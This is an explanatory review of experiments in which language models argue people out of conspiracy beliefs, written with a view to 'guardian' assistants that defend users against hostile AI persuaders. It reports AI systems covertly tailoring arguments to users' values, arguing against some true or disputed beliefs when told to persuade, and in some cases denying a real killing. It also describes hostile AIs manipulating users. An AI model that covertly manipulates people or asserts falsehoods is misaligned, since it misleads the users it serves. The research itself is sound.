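# Evidence that conversations with AI can correct false beliefs, and what it implies for guardian assistants

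## What a guardian assistant would do, and how belief change is measured

A guardian assistant is an AI system that works for a user and helps them recognize, resist or recover from manipulation by others, including other AI systems. The idea is still mostly a proposal. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note on tools for better decisions, describes "guardian angels", systems that flag a choice the user might seriously regret and help the user think it over. In *Guardian Angel* (2025), the essayist Gwern proposes a more personal system, a "digital twin" that emulates one user and protects, among other things, that user's cognitive security (roughly, cybersecurity for the mind). A system with that much influence over someone's choices could also constrain or manipulate that person, and Forethought calls such systems "fallen angels".

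Much of the hope for guardian assistants comes from psychology experiments. Since 2024, researchers have found that a short conversation with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can weaken a person's belief in a conspiracy theory or another false claim. In most of those experiments, a willing participant talked with a truthful AI and nobody argued the other side. A guardian assistant would often face a hostile persuader, meaning an AI system that tries to move a person toward a false belief or a harmful choice. It is an open question how much of the effect would remain under those conditions.

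### Three tasks

The work divides into correction, help during manipulation, and repair afterwards.

Correction is the simplest to set up. In a debunking dialogue, the user has already stated a false belief, and the assistant argues against it with reasons and evidence. The claim to argue against is clear from the start, and the assistant does not have to respond quickly.

To help a user during manipulation, a guardian assistant has to notice the manipulation while it is happening, speak up before the user decides, and get the user to trust it over a hostile persuader that may be more capable than it is. It also has to keep quiet when the other adviser is honest, since an assistant that warns about everyone is of little use.

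Repair begins after the manipulation has worked, when the user may have handed over money or a password and may hold several new beliefs that support each other. Worse, the user may not know they were manipulated. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that cyberattacks eventually become visible, while attacks on a person's thinking often do not, even in hindsight. In a debunking dialogue, the participant tells the AI which belief to discuss, but a manipulated user might not know which one to name.

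Most experiments test only correction, but some test other approaches. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second AI that watched a conversation and privately advised the user, which cut a hostile AI's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4% among 120 participants. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a warning given before the conversation. Correction experiments provide only indirect evidence about repair, because they start from a belief that the participant has already identified and described.

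### How a study of belief change works

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, used a procedure adapted from their 2024 experiments on conspiracy believers. Participants describe a conspiracy theory they find credible, then give the evidence or experiences behind their belief. A language model condenses each answer into one statement, called the focal belief. Participants rate their confidence in that statement on a slider from 0 ("Definitely false") through 50 ("Uncertain") to 100 ("Definitely true"), whose units are called belief points. The researchers exclude anyone who starts below 50 from the analysis as a nonbeliever.

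Each participant is then randomly assigned either to talk with an AI that argues against the focal belief or to have a control conversation, in this case about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. Afterwards everyone rates the same statement again. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average at the start, so a difference between them at the end should come from the conversation.

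The control conversation guards mainly against regression to the mean. A single rating reflects both steady conviction and noise, such as a mood, a recent video or a careless drag of the slider. A study that admits only people with high ratings will include too many whose ratings were raised by noise that day. When they are asked again, their average rating will tend to fall, even if nobody has argued with them. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* describes how easily such a drop is mistaken for the effect of a program when there is no comparable group. Controls are selected in the same way, so their average falls by about the same amount.

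### An invented example

Suppose that two groups of people who believe a theory both start with an average belief rating of 80. After the treated group has a debunking dialogue, its average is 64 and the control group's is 79.

Belief fell by 16 points in the treated group and by 1 point in the control group, which received no correction, so the effect of the dialogue is 15 points, or 19% of the starting belief of 80. To compare this with a study that used a different scale, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation of the ratings, which gives the standardized effect, d. If the starting ratings have a standard deviation of 16, d is 15/16, or about 0.94, which is large by the conventions of psychology. The average treated person still leans toward believing the theory, with a rating of 64.

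The invented numbers are close to real ones. In the second of the two experiments by Costello and colleagues, belief ratings among treated believers fell 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, while those of controls fell 1.4 points. The standardized effect was 0.88.

Average belief can fall by about 20% without 20% of people changing their minds. Suppose 100 treated people all start at 80. If everyone drops to 64, the average falls by 20%, but nobody crosses the midpoint of 50. If 20 people drop to 0 and the other 80 stay at 80, the average is also 64, but a fifth of the group has abandoned the theory. Distinguishing these cases requires counting the people who cross the midpoint. In that second experiment, 23.1% of treated participants who began above 50 ended below it (75 of 324), compared with 1.5% of controls (3 of 197). The 23.1% is easy to confuse with the 18% fall in average belief because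 the figures are close, but they measure different things and need not be similar. The count is also crude, since it includes someone who moves from 51 to 49 but not someone who moves from 100 to 55.

The standardized effect (d) also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on which standard deviation the change in belief is divided by. Excluding people who start below 50 limits the starting ratings to half the scale, which makes their standard deviation small. It grows after the dialogue because some people move a lot and others hardly at all. In the main condition of the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the standard deviation rose from 15.6 to 24.6, and belief fell by 10.9 points. The researchers divided this change by the average of the two standard deviations, which gives a d of 0.54. Dividing by the starting one alone would give 0.70. If a survey of the general public,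 including both believers and skeptics, had a standard deviation of 30, the hypothetical 15-point effect would give a d of 0.5 instead of 0.94. A large d from a study of committed believers may therefore reflect fewer points of movement than the same d from a broader sample.

### Dropout and the wish to please

Random assignment protects a study only as long as people stay in it. For example, the tenth of the treated group whom the AI annoyed most, and didn't persuade at all, might quit before the second rating, leaving a group that averages 64. If those people had stayed and answered 80, the average would have been 65.6, and the effect would have been 13.4 points instead of 15. Unequal dropout between groups is the clear warning sign, though dropout at the same rate in every group can still hide a problem.

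In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, about 5.1% of people left the debunking dialogue before the final rating, compared with 2.4% in the control conversation. When the researchers included these people and assumed their beliefs had not changed, the estimated difference between treatment and control shrank only from about 13 points to 12.5. This is reassuring, but the adjustment would understate the problem if some people left angrier and more convinced than they came.

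Demand effects are harder to rule out. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, by the economists de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, defines them as occurring when participants distort their behavior in a misguided attempt to please the experimenter. A control conversation does not help much, because someone whom an AI has contradicted for several rounds can make a good guess at which answer the researchers would like, while someone who has just chatted about cats has no idea.

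There is some evidence that people do not act on such guesses. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs from political science with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers hoped to find. They reported that this did not alter the results, and that even paying people to give the expected answer did not consistently produce demand effects. But those were surveys, and people may respond differently to a polite, persistent conversation partner. Costello and colleagues tested a closer case by telling one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. If participants were reporting weaker beliefs to please the researchers, the announcement should have made the fall larger. Belief fell by 9.1 points in that group and by 10.9 without the announcement. The results show no sign of a large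 demand effect, but there may be a small one, since the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of at least six or seven points.

The first rating may also affect the second, because people may want to look consistent or may start to doubt a belief simply because someone asked about it. Political scientists had largely dismissed this concern, but *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* argues that their evidence was limited to six experiments with fairly practiced survey-takers. The order of the questions seems to matter little for debunking dialogues. Belief still fell by 10.3 points when Costello and colleagues took the first rating before participants laid out their evidence instead of after.

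### The record before AI dialogues

Psychologists tested corrections long before language models were used to deliver them, and several meta-analyses have pooled the results. The most encouraging, *Debunking* (Chan et al., 2017), covered 6,878 people and found that corrections had a large effect (d between 1.14 and 1.33). Even so, much of the misinformation's effect on people's beliefs remained after the correction (d between 0.75 and 1.06). The studies also tested corrections under favorable conditions, because the researchers supplied the misinformation themselves before retracting it, so participants had no long-standing belief to give up.

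Conspiracy theories that people already believe are harder to correct. A 2023 review of 25 studies, *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, found that most interventions did not change belief, and that the most effective ones taught critical thinking or encouraged an analytical mindset. The psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz later pooled 273 effects from 27,996 people in *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* and found an average effect of 0.16 (in g, a measure similar to d). With the 16-point spread in the invented example, that would be two or three belief points. Interventions that checked facts and tailored their content to the specific belief could exceed 0.3. The evidence is weak in places, as 82% of the studies were at high risk of bias.

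The evidence on correcting false beliefs about scientific topics such as vaccines and climate change is disputed. Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis concluded that attempts to debunk science-related misinformation were, on average, not successful. They originally reported an average effect of d = 0.19, which fell to 0.11 after they corrected coding mistakes, and neither value differs reliably from zero. Hu, Lu and Yang reran the analysis in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* (2025) and reproduced the main results, so the dispute is over how to interpret the effect size.

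It combines two quantities. One is the correction effect, which is how far belief falls when people receive a correction. The other is how much of the misinformation's influence remains afterwards, and this went into the average with a minus sign. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares the method to judging a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five: count five pounds of success, subtract five pounds of failure, and the diet did nothing. Separated, the correction effect was 0.48 and the remaining influence 0.39. (Simmons, who distrusts such averages in general, advises against citing even these.)

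Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same objection and estimated that 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis had taken it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to*, went through the same 52 papers and found only six that did so. They wrote that they had never suggested that corrections have no effect, and they gave the correction effect alone as 0.39, using a different statistical model from Simmons's. They defend the combined score partly because only 28% of the experiments had measured both quantities, and partly because they use "debunk" to mean falsifying a misconception, not merely reducing belief in it.

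The two sides largely agree that corrections lower belief in scientific falsehoods and that much of the belief survives. Butler and colleagues have the better case on how to summarize this, because a zero on the combined scale means that as much belief was corrected as persisted, and few readers would guess that from "not successful". The distinction matters for AI because a study of people who already believe a conspiracy theory can measure only a correction effect. Nobody measured those people's beliefs before they came across the theory. The older figure to compare it with is therefore 0.39, not 0.11, after allowing for the different spreads.

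Two weeks after that exchange appeared, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association came out, co-written by Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, who had been on opposite sides of the exchange, among others. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) reports that debunking reduces false beliefs without eliminating them, and that the effect fades. It adds that fact-checkers need time for each claim, while falsehoods are quick to make, and that corrections often miss the people who need them, in part because believers avoid them. A language model can take over much of the labor, since it can reply to each person's own reasons in seconds. These experiments don't show whether it can overcome avoidance, because the believers in them had signed up for a study and stayed for the conversation.

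## The 2024 experiments on conspiracy believers and their 2026 correction

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in *Science* in September 2024, is the best-known study of debunking dialogues. In two experiments, conspiracy believers talked for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most capable models. Their belief in a theory they had named themselves fell by about 20%.

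Many psychologists would have expected this to fail. One popular explanation is that people take up conspiracy theories to satisfy needs such as control, certainty or feeling unique, and that someone who wants a theory to be true will find a way around the facts. Costello and colleagues suspected instead that the facts offered to believers had not been good enough. Believers often know more about their theory than the skeptics who argue with them. Two people who think the moon landing was staged may also have different reasons, so a prepared rebuttal can miss what convinced either of them. A language model can draw on a huge range of information and answer the particular reasons a person gives.

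In 2026 the researchers reported mistakes in their data and in how they had screened participants, and they have since corrected the sample sizes. The headline figure is still about 20%. The detailed effect sizes below are the original 2024 figures.

### From naming a theory to rating it again

The first experiment ran in January 2024 with Americans from a paid online panel, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants first rated 15 popular conspiracy theories from a standard questionnaire. They then named a theory, which did not have to be one of the 15, gave their evidence for it, and rated GPT-4 Turbo's one-sentence summary. *Just the Facts* later adapted these last three steps.

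The analysis left out people who named no real conspiracy theory, people who rated their belief in it below 50 and people whose theory the AI had summarized wrongly. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to a debunking dialogue and 40% to a control conversation. They told all participants that they would be talking with an AI, even though earlier studies had typically found people less receptive to corrections and advice labeled as coming from one.

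For a debunking dialogue, the researchers gave the model the participant's focal belief, rating and reasons, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the person to give up the belief. The conversation opened with the participant's own explanation and ran for three rounds. The model had no web search, so its evidence came from its training. Afterwards the participant rated the focal belief again, and then the 15 theories from the questionnaire.

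The AI wrote much more than the participants in these conversations, and its messages often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists. The researchers also opened a public website, DebunkBot, that used much the same procedure. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) found that most of the AI's messages there exceeded 400 words, while most of the visitors' had fewer than 50. Dollman also tried the site, arguing that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. The AI called it "natural to question these coincidences" and then argued against the idea at length. Dollman found the replies friendly in a customer-service way and a little evasive. The best answer came when Dollman asked for the single most damaging piece of evidence against a leak.

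Some participants were more enthusiastic. One, who had been discussing the Illuminati, a secret society that supposedly controls world events, told the AI that this was "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense". In the same message, the participant called the conversation helpful "in my conclusion of rather the Illuminati is actually real". It is unclear from this what the participant concluded, whereas a rating on a scale would show whether the belief had weakened or strengthened.

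### How far belief fell

The second experiment, in February and March 2024, repeated the procedure with a few changes. In the first experiment, a suspiciously large share of participants had named a conspiracy theory, possibly because the questionnaire had just reminded them of 15. So the researchers dropped the questionnaire and explained what a conspiracy theory is before asking participants to name one. They also disabled pasting to make it harder for participants to have another chatbot write their answers.

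| Original results, 2024 | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief beyond the control group's | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |
| 95% confidence interval (range of plausible values) | 13.8 to 19.7 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
| Standardized effect (d) | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| Fall within the treated group | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall within the control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The widely cited 20% fall in belief is for the treated group alone. After subtracting the fall in the control group, the effect is about 20% in the first experiment and 16 or 17% in the second, so the second result is somewhat weaker than the 20% figure.

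Both standardized effects are far above the average of 0.16 that Stasielowicz found for earlier interventions against conspiracy beliefs. Part of the difference comes from the narrow spread of believers' ratings. If the standard deviation were 30, the same falls in belief would give d values of about 0.56 and 0.41, still more than twice the older average.

In the first experiment, 27.4% of treated participants ended below 50, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of controls. The conversation therefore moved about a quarter of believers to the doubting side, but most stayed at 50 or above.

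One possible weakness is that the AI wrote the statement each participant rated. If its summary made a theory sound cruder than the participant's view, the participant might reject the summary and keep the view. Costello and colleagues checked this using 303 cases in which the focal belief closely resembled one of the 15 questionnaire items, which the AI had not written. Ratings of those items fell 12.0 points more in the treated group than in the control group, which is less than 16.8 points but still substantial. In a smaller supplementary study, which recruited from a different supplier whose participants tend to pay less attention and mostly answer commercial surveys, the fall was 11.0 points larger than the control group's.

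### The most committed believers

The size of the effect did not differ reliably between kinds of conspiracy theory. Belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election fell by 10.6 points relative to controls, and belief in theories about the COVID-19 pandemic by 11.8. Both subjects were politically charged, and many participants had presumably argued about them before.

Differences between people were larger. Participants rated how important the theory was to their understanding of the world, and belief fell less among those who rated it more important. At the highest level of importance, belief fell by 5.8 points relative to controls, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4. The true effect in this group could be anywhere from near zero to near the average for the whole second experiment. Belief fell more, by 9.1 points, among people who believed nearly everything on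 the 15-item questionnaire.

In *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a commentary that *Science* printed alongside the paper, Bonnefon and Bago (2024) concluded that sufficiently compelling evidence can counter even deeply entrenched views. Countering a view may only weaken it slightly, though, and someone who starts at 95 and drops six points is still nearly certain. Still, the results contradict the claim that evidence cannot sway such people at all, which Costello and colleagues had set out to test.

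The dialogues also worked better on people who trusted generative AI and on people who trusted institutions. Even participants with minimal trust in AI lowered their belief by a median of about 10 points, according to a statistical model of how the effect varied between people. But nobody in these experiments was trying to lower that trust. A hostile persuader could tell its target that other AI systems are biased or controlled by the conspirators, and the guardian assistant would then start at a disadvantage.

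### Other theories and what people said they would do

The debunking dialogues also reduced belief in theories they had not covered. In the first experiment, average belief in the questionnaire theories, excluding any that matched the focal belief, fell by 3.1 points in the treated group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. This average includes many theories that participants had never believed. For theories they believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points after a debunking dialogue and 3.3 after a control conversation.

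The control figure shows regression to the mean. Without a control group, the spillover would have looked about 50% larger than it was. The remaining difference between the groups, about 6 points, is roughly a third of the effect on the focal belief. This is encouraging for repair after manipulation, when a user may hold several false beliefs and mention only one. However, beliefs planted to support one another could behave differently from a loose collection of famous conspiracy theories.

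In the second experiment, the researchers asked about behavior. Treated participants were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted the theory (by 0.39 in standardized units) and to ignore or argue against people who believed it (0.42). Their interest in protesting in support of the theory did not change reliably, but few had wanted to protest in the first place.

These are all intentions. The researchers also tried to observe an actual choice, but the attempt failed. GPT-4 Turbo, which had argued against each participant's conspiracy theory for three rounds, also wrote a petition against the theory for the participant to sign. Many of the petitions did not oppose the theory. One person who thought the government was hiding aliens received a petition for more government transparency about aliens. When crowd workers checked 404 of the petitions, most raters agreed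 that the petition opposed the theory in only 199 cases, so the researchers discarded the measure.

### Whether the AI told the truth

Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to review example conversations on each of the 11 main types of conspiracy theory. The checker examined 128 claims by the AI and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false, and found no political bias in any of them.

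That is a good record for a model without web search, but the sample is small for an experiment with more than a thousand debunking dialogues. If 2% of the AI's claims had been false, a random sample of 128 would still contain no false ones about one time in thirteen. The claims were also checked one at a time, so the check could not show whether the AI had left out awkward facts that an even-handed adviser would have mentioned. That is a real possibility when an AI is instructed to persuade.

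The instruction also made no exception for true theories. In 1.2% of cases, the participant had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments. The researchers tested whether the AI would talk these people out of a correct belief. Their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to controls, with a confidence interval from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The effects for true and false conspiracies differed by about 21 points, a statistically significant difference.

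This is weak evidence that the dialogues separate truth from falsehood. The 1.2% is about two dozen people, split between treatment and control, and famous, well-documented conspiracies are the easy cases. Dollman's conversation about a laboratory leak was harder, because the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. The AI argued against the belief, as it had been told to. A guardian assistant with the same instruction would argue users out of positions on some open questions as well as out of false beliefs.

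### The expression of concern and the corrected data

The paper quickly became famous, and in February 2026 it won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science*. Three months later, the authors told the journal that they had found problems. On June 11, *Science* issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of unresolved questions about a paper. Retraction Watch reported this in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

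The AAAS summary by Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, describes two main faults. The analysis code had not applied the participant screening rules as the manuscript described, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Together these made it hard for others to reproduce some of the published numbers. The authors gave *Science* a corrected analysis, redone from the raw data, and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

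The manuscript already contained participant counts that do not add up. It lists 774 people for the first experiment and 1,553 for the second, a total of 2,327, but the abstract gives 2,190. Exclusions probably explain most of the gap. About 9% of people in the second experiment said the AI had summarized their theory wrongly, and the study's rules excluded them. Removing them would leave about 1,407 people, the same number as in the manuscript's breakdown by gender. The total would then be 2,181, nine short of the abstract's figure.

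On September 29, 2026, the authors posted corrected files in the paper's public data record, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). After screening, the first experiment has 748 participants and the second 1,346. The main analysis covers the 2,044 of these 2,094 people who rated their focal belief both before and after the conversation, 146 fewer than the 2,190 in the original abstract. The revised abstract still reports a reduction in belief of about 20%, and that the effect lasted two months, reached people with entrenched beliefs and spread to other theories. A fuller package on the repository Zenodo contains the corrected figures and a list of the changes.

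The data record also documents a smaller mismatch between the manuscript and the original code. The manuscript says its main estimate uses robust standard errors, which allow the ratings to vary more in one group than in the other, but the code used ordinary standard errors. The correction follows the code. This choice affects the confidence intervals but not the estimated effects.

Screening mistakes are serious in general, because the choice of whom to exclude can often determine a study's result. They are less worrying here because the rules concerned what participants had said before the dialogue began. Applying those rules badly would change which believers the study describes, but it would not by itself make the treated group's belief fall further than the control group's. Extra rows in the dataset could distort the result more, and the evidence that they did not comes from the researchers'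 own reanalysis. *Science* was still evaluating that reanalysis when it published the notice, and searches in early December 2026 found no final correction from the journal.

Other experiments give a better reason for confidence. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments there. He gave no sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers can't tell how close the match was, but this is the only one of these checks that comes from outside the original team. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also found an effect of about 13 points in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, close to the 12.3 points in the second experiment of 2024. Faulty rows in one dataset are unlikely to explain all of these results. Nyhan thinks journals should rerun an article's full analysis from the authors' data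 and code before accepting it.

### Willing participants and no opponent

The correction does not change the main limits of the design. The participants were Americans who took surveys for money. They had agreed to talk and had passed a short writing test meant to keep out bots and people unwilling to answer open questions. Costello and colleagues note that they did not test people who take part in conspiracy groups or events, and they doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk with such a chatbot. They suggest taking the corrections to people instead, for example through AI-written answers to internet searches about a conspiracy theory or accounts that reply to posts on social media, but readers can scroll past either.

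The public DebunkBot site shows what happens when people aren't paid to take part, but it provides little evidence about unwilling believers. It had more than 30,000 visitors in its first few months, and the vast majority left without finishing a conversation. Among those who finished and let researchers use their data, Dollman found that 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The most common pattern was to start and end with a certainty of 100. There was no control group, so some of the movement in both directions is probably noise. The visitors were also mostly well-educated Democrats who had come to try out a debunking chatbot, and some were probably joking.

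In both experiments, only the participant argued for the conspiracy theory. No third party disputed the AI's evidence, offered another explanation or questioned its motives, and participants rated their belief again right after the conversation. They then went back to their usual friends, websites and videos, and the effect was still there in surveys ten days and two months later. Those sources gave them some exposure to the other side, but the people they heard from did not know what the AI had said and were not trying to answer it. A hostile persuader in a live conversation could ask the user what the guardian assistant had said and answer it point by point.

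## Trials on other false beliefs, breaking news and prejudice

A hostile persuader could pick any subject, from a vaccine to a shooting that happened that morning, so a guardian assistant would need to work on more than the conspiracy theories tested in the 2024 experiments. Trials on other false beliefs have found effects in the same direction, most smaller than the 12 to 17 points first reported.

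| Subject | Participants | Model | Comparison | Fall in focal belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic conspiracy theories | 1,224 US adults | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Unrelated conversation | 13.1 points |
| Fraud in the 2020 US election, first experiment | 1,170 Republicans | GPT-4 Turbo | Contradiction without reasons | 4.1 points |
| Fraud in the 2020 US election, second experiment | 598 Republicans | GPT-4 Turbo | Unrelated conversation | 4.4 points |
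| The 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life | 472 US adults | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Unrelated conversation | 7.0 points |
| The 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk | 1,042 US adults | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unrelated conversation | 7.5 points |
| COVID-19 conspiracy theories | 554 adults | A chatbot labeled as AI | Control group | 7.9 points |

### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Antisemitic conspiracy theories looked hard to correct because they are centuries old and often go together with prejudice. In January 2025, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested debunking dialogues on them for *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report published by the Anti-Defamation League, a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism. They surveyed 2,432 Americans, split roughly equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Half rated at least one of six antisemitic theories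 above 50, and more than a tenth gave such a rating to the claim that the evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated.

The 1,224 believers then took part in the experiment. One group talked with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to argue mostly from facts and not to scold. Another discussed the pros and cons of working from home. A third did the same, then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

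The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated conversation (d = 0.64) and by 9.3 points more than the bare warning, so the warning alone lowered it by about four points. The comparison with the warning helps address demand effects, since anyone who has read the warning knows which answer the researchers would prefer. Rabb and colleagues conclude that demand effects cannot explain their result. That is slightly too strong, because several rounds of polite argument may create more pressure to give way than one blunt message, but the pressure would have to be much greater to explain a nine-point difference.

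The case for tailored replies looks strong here, because participants gave very different reasons for believing the same theory. The "Great Replacement", in this version, accuses Jewish groups of deliberately changing the makeup of the US population. Among the 112 people who discussed it, 60% of the distinct claims were each made by only one person.

The researchers also asked how favorably participants viewed Jews, again from 0 to 100. On average the dialogue made no reliable difference (about one point), but most people had started out favorable. Among the 266 who had not, favorability rose 7.3 points more than in the control group, with a confidence interval from 3.5 to 11.2. The researchers had planned to check whether the effect depended on starting attitudes, so this is better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards, but the sample is small because the 266 people were split between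 three groups. These participants also gave up less of their belief in the conspiracy theory than others did, so it is less certain that the weaker belief caused the warmer attitude.

### Fraud in the 2020 election

Claims that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election were much harder to shift. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues ran two experiments before the 2024 election with 1,802 Republicans who believed these claims. The supplement's breakdown covers 1,768 of them. Their average age was 56, and 87% had voted for Trump in 2020.

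The first experiment compared two ways of arguing. In the information-tailored dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo answered the claims and reasons the participant had given. In the values-tailored dialogue, it also received a summary of what the participant had said about their values and was told to fit its arguments to those values without making this obvious. The comparison group talked with an AI that told them they were wrong but was instructed not to use evidence or reasoning.

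In the first experiment, the information-tailored dialogue lowered the focal belief by 4.1 points more than bare contradiction did. In the second, it lowered the belief by 4.4 points more than a conversation about cats and dogs did. Participants' ratings of how likely it was that fraud had changed the result fell by 3.7 and 3.6 points. Their expectations of a fair count in 2024 did not change reliably in either experiment.

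Dialogue tailored to people's values had an effect of about two points on the focal belief, too small to distinguish from the effect of bare contradiction, although the paper's abstract describes both kinds of dialogue as successful. A guardian assistant probably shouldn't use this method anyway, because secretly choosing arguments to fit someone's values comes close to the manipulation the assistant is supposed to prevent.

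It is unclear why these effects are less than half the 10.6 points that the 2024 experiments found for theories about the same election. The first experiment used bare contradiction as the comparison, which might itself have changed people's beliefs a little, but the second used an unrelated conversation and found about the same effect. People may have been less willing to change their minds as the election approached, or the 2024 figure, which came from a subgroup, may have been too high. Dropout explains little of the difference. In the first experiment, about 15% of people left the information-tailored chat, against 7% for bare contradiction, but the effects in the two experiments were still between 2.9 and 3.9 points when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had not changed.

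The abstract of *Dialogues on Democracy* also reports that the strongest deniers changed the most. The supplement gives reason to doubt this. In most of its tests, the effect did not depend on starting belief, and the one clear exception in its simplest models went in the opposite direction. Low starting ratings tended to rise and high ones to fall, whichever conversation people had, as regression to the mean would produce.

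A far smaller study, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, found that participants' views barely changed. Only 15 people had the debunking dialogue and 10 had the comparison conversation, so the study was too small to detect a four-point effect, and probably too small to detect a twelve-point one.

### Two shootings in the news

Famous conspiracy theories have been debunked for decades, and a language model's training data includes much of that work, but nobody has had time to debunk a theory about last week's news. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether dialogues with a language model also reduce belief in such new theories.

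The first experiment began three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania on July 13, 2024. The gunman was dead and had left no manifesto, and his motive was unknown. The second began six days after the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, at a Utah university on September 10, 2025. By then the police had a suspect in custody, and some of his messages were public.

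In both experiments, participants described and rated their own belief in the usual way. Half then had a debunking dialogue of at least five rounds with one of Google's Gemini models. A quarter debated cats and dogs with the AI, and the rest read a list of 15 facts about the shooting, with news sources. Another model sorted their written answers, and the analysis included everyone whose answer showed at least possible belief in a conspiracy. This rule was looser than the 2024 cutoff of 50, so the samples included some people who were only suspicious.

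The models had finished training before the shootings, so the researchers listed the confirmed facts, disproved rumors and open questions in the instructions. The 2024 instructions ended with a line of made-up computer code containing settings such as "LincolnMode". The researchers removed that line for the second experiment, and the effect was no smaller. In that experiment, the model could also search the web to check facts.

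Compared with the unrelated conversation, the conversation about the participant's belief lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, with d just under 0.4 in both. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points. The list alone therefore lowered belief by only about a point, even though the Kirk list was almost identical to the background in the model's instructions. The benefit came mostly from having an interlocutor apply the facts to the participant's own suspicions.

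### Arguing with few facts

To see how the models had argued, the researchers had GPT-4o label the strategy used in every sentence the models wrote. Its labels matched the majority of human raters on 92% of 300 test sentences. The researchers then compared the results with dialogues from *Just the Facts* about older conspiracy theories.

After the attempt on Trump's life, the AI relied about 10 percentage points less than usual on facts and logic, and more on caution. It argued that missing information is not evidence of a cover-up, urged people to check reliable sources, and asked questions such as "What kind of evidence would support or challenge your suspicions?" After Kirk's death, when more was known, the AI used close to its usual mix of strategies, but put more emphasis on the harm conspiracy theories do.

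These strategies are encouraging for a guardian assistant, which will often have to advise someone before the facts are known. However, the models chose the strategies themselves instead of being assigned them at random, so the experiments cannot show that the appeals to caution changed people's minds. Costello and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that beliefs only a few days old are not yet firmly held and have little evidence behind them. If so, correcting a belief early would be easier than correcting it later, even with fewer facts to cite.

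### What did not move

Trust in the official explanation of the attempt on Trump's life did not rise reliably. Officials had explained little beyond admitting that security had failed. In the Kirk experiment, the dialogue raised trust by 5.1 points relative to the unrelated conversation, but not reliably more than reading the list of facts did. The researchers also asked about support for political violence, and the dialogue had no effect on it. Support averaged only about 12 points out of 100 in the control group, so it had little room to fall.

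More people quit the debunking dialogues than the other tasks. In the first experiment, 32 people left the dialogue before the end, compared with three for the unrelated chat about pets and none for the list of facts. The main results count these people as unchanged. Under harsher assumptions about the people who left, the dialogues still did better than the unrelated conversation in both experiments, but they reliably did better than the list of facts only in the second, which was larger and preregistered.

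### The model that denied a death

In 34 of the debunking dialogues about Kirk (about one in thirty), Gemini 2.5 Pro told the participant that Kirk had not been killed. The model's training data ended before the shooting, but its instructions described the killing in detail, and it could search the web.

In 27 of the 34 cases where the model wrongly denied Kirk's death, the participant's answers had shown no belief in a conspiracy. Only seven of the cases involved people in the main analysis. By a rough count, the model denied the death to about 6% of the nonbelievers it talked to and 1% of the believers. A likely reason is that the model was instructed to argue against a false belief, and nonbelievers had offered only the news of his death. Because the model was trained when Kirk was alive, it could have treated that news as the conspiracy theory.

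Leaving out these conversations changes none of the estimated effects by more than 0.12 points. This is reassuring about the experiment's results but is very little evidence of safety, because the experiment measured how far believers moved away from a conspiracy theory. A well-informed person who came away doubting a real event would barely affect that measure.

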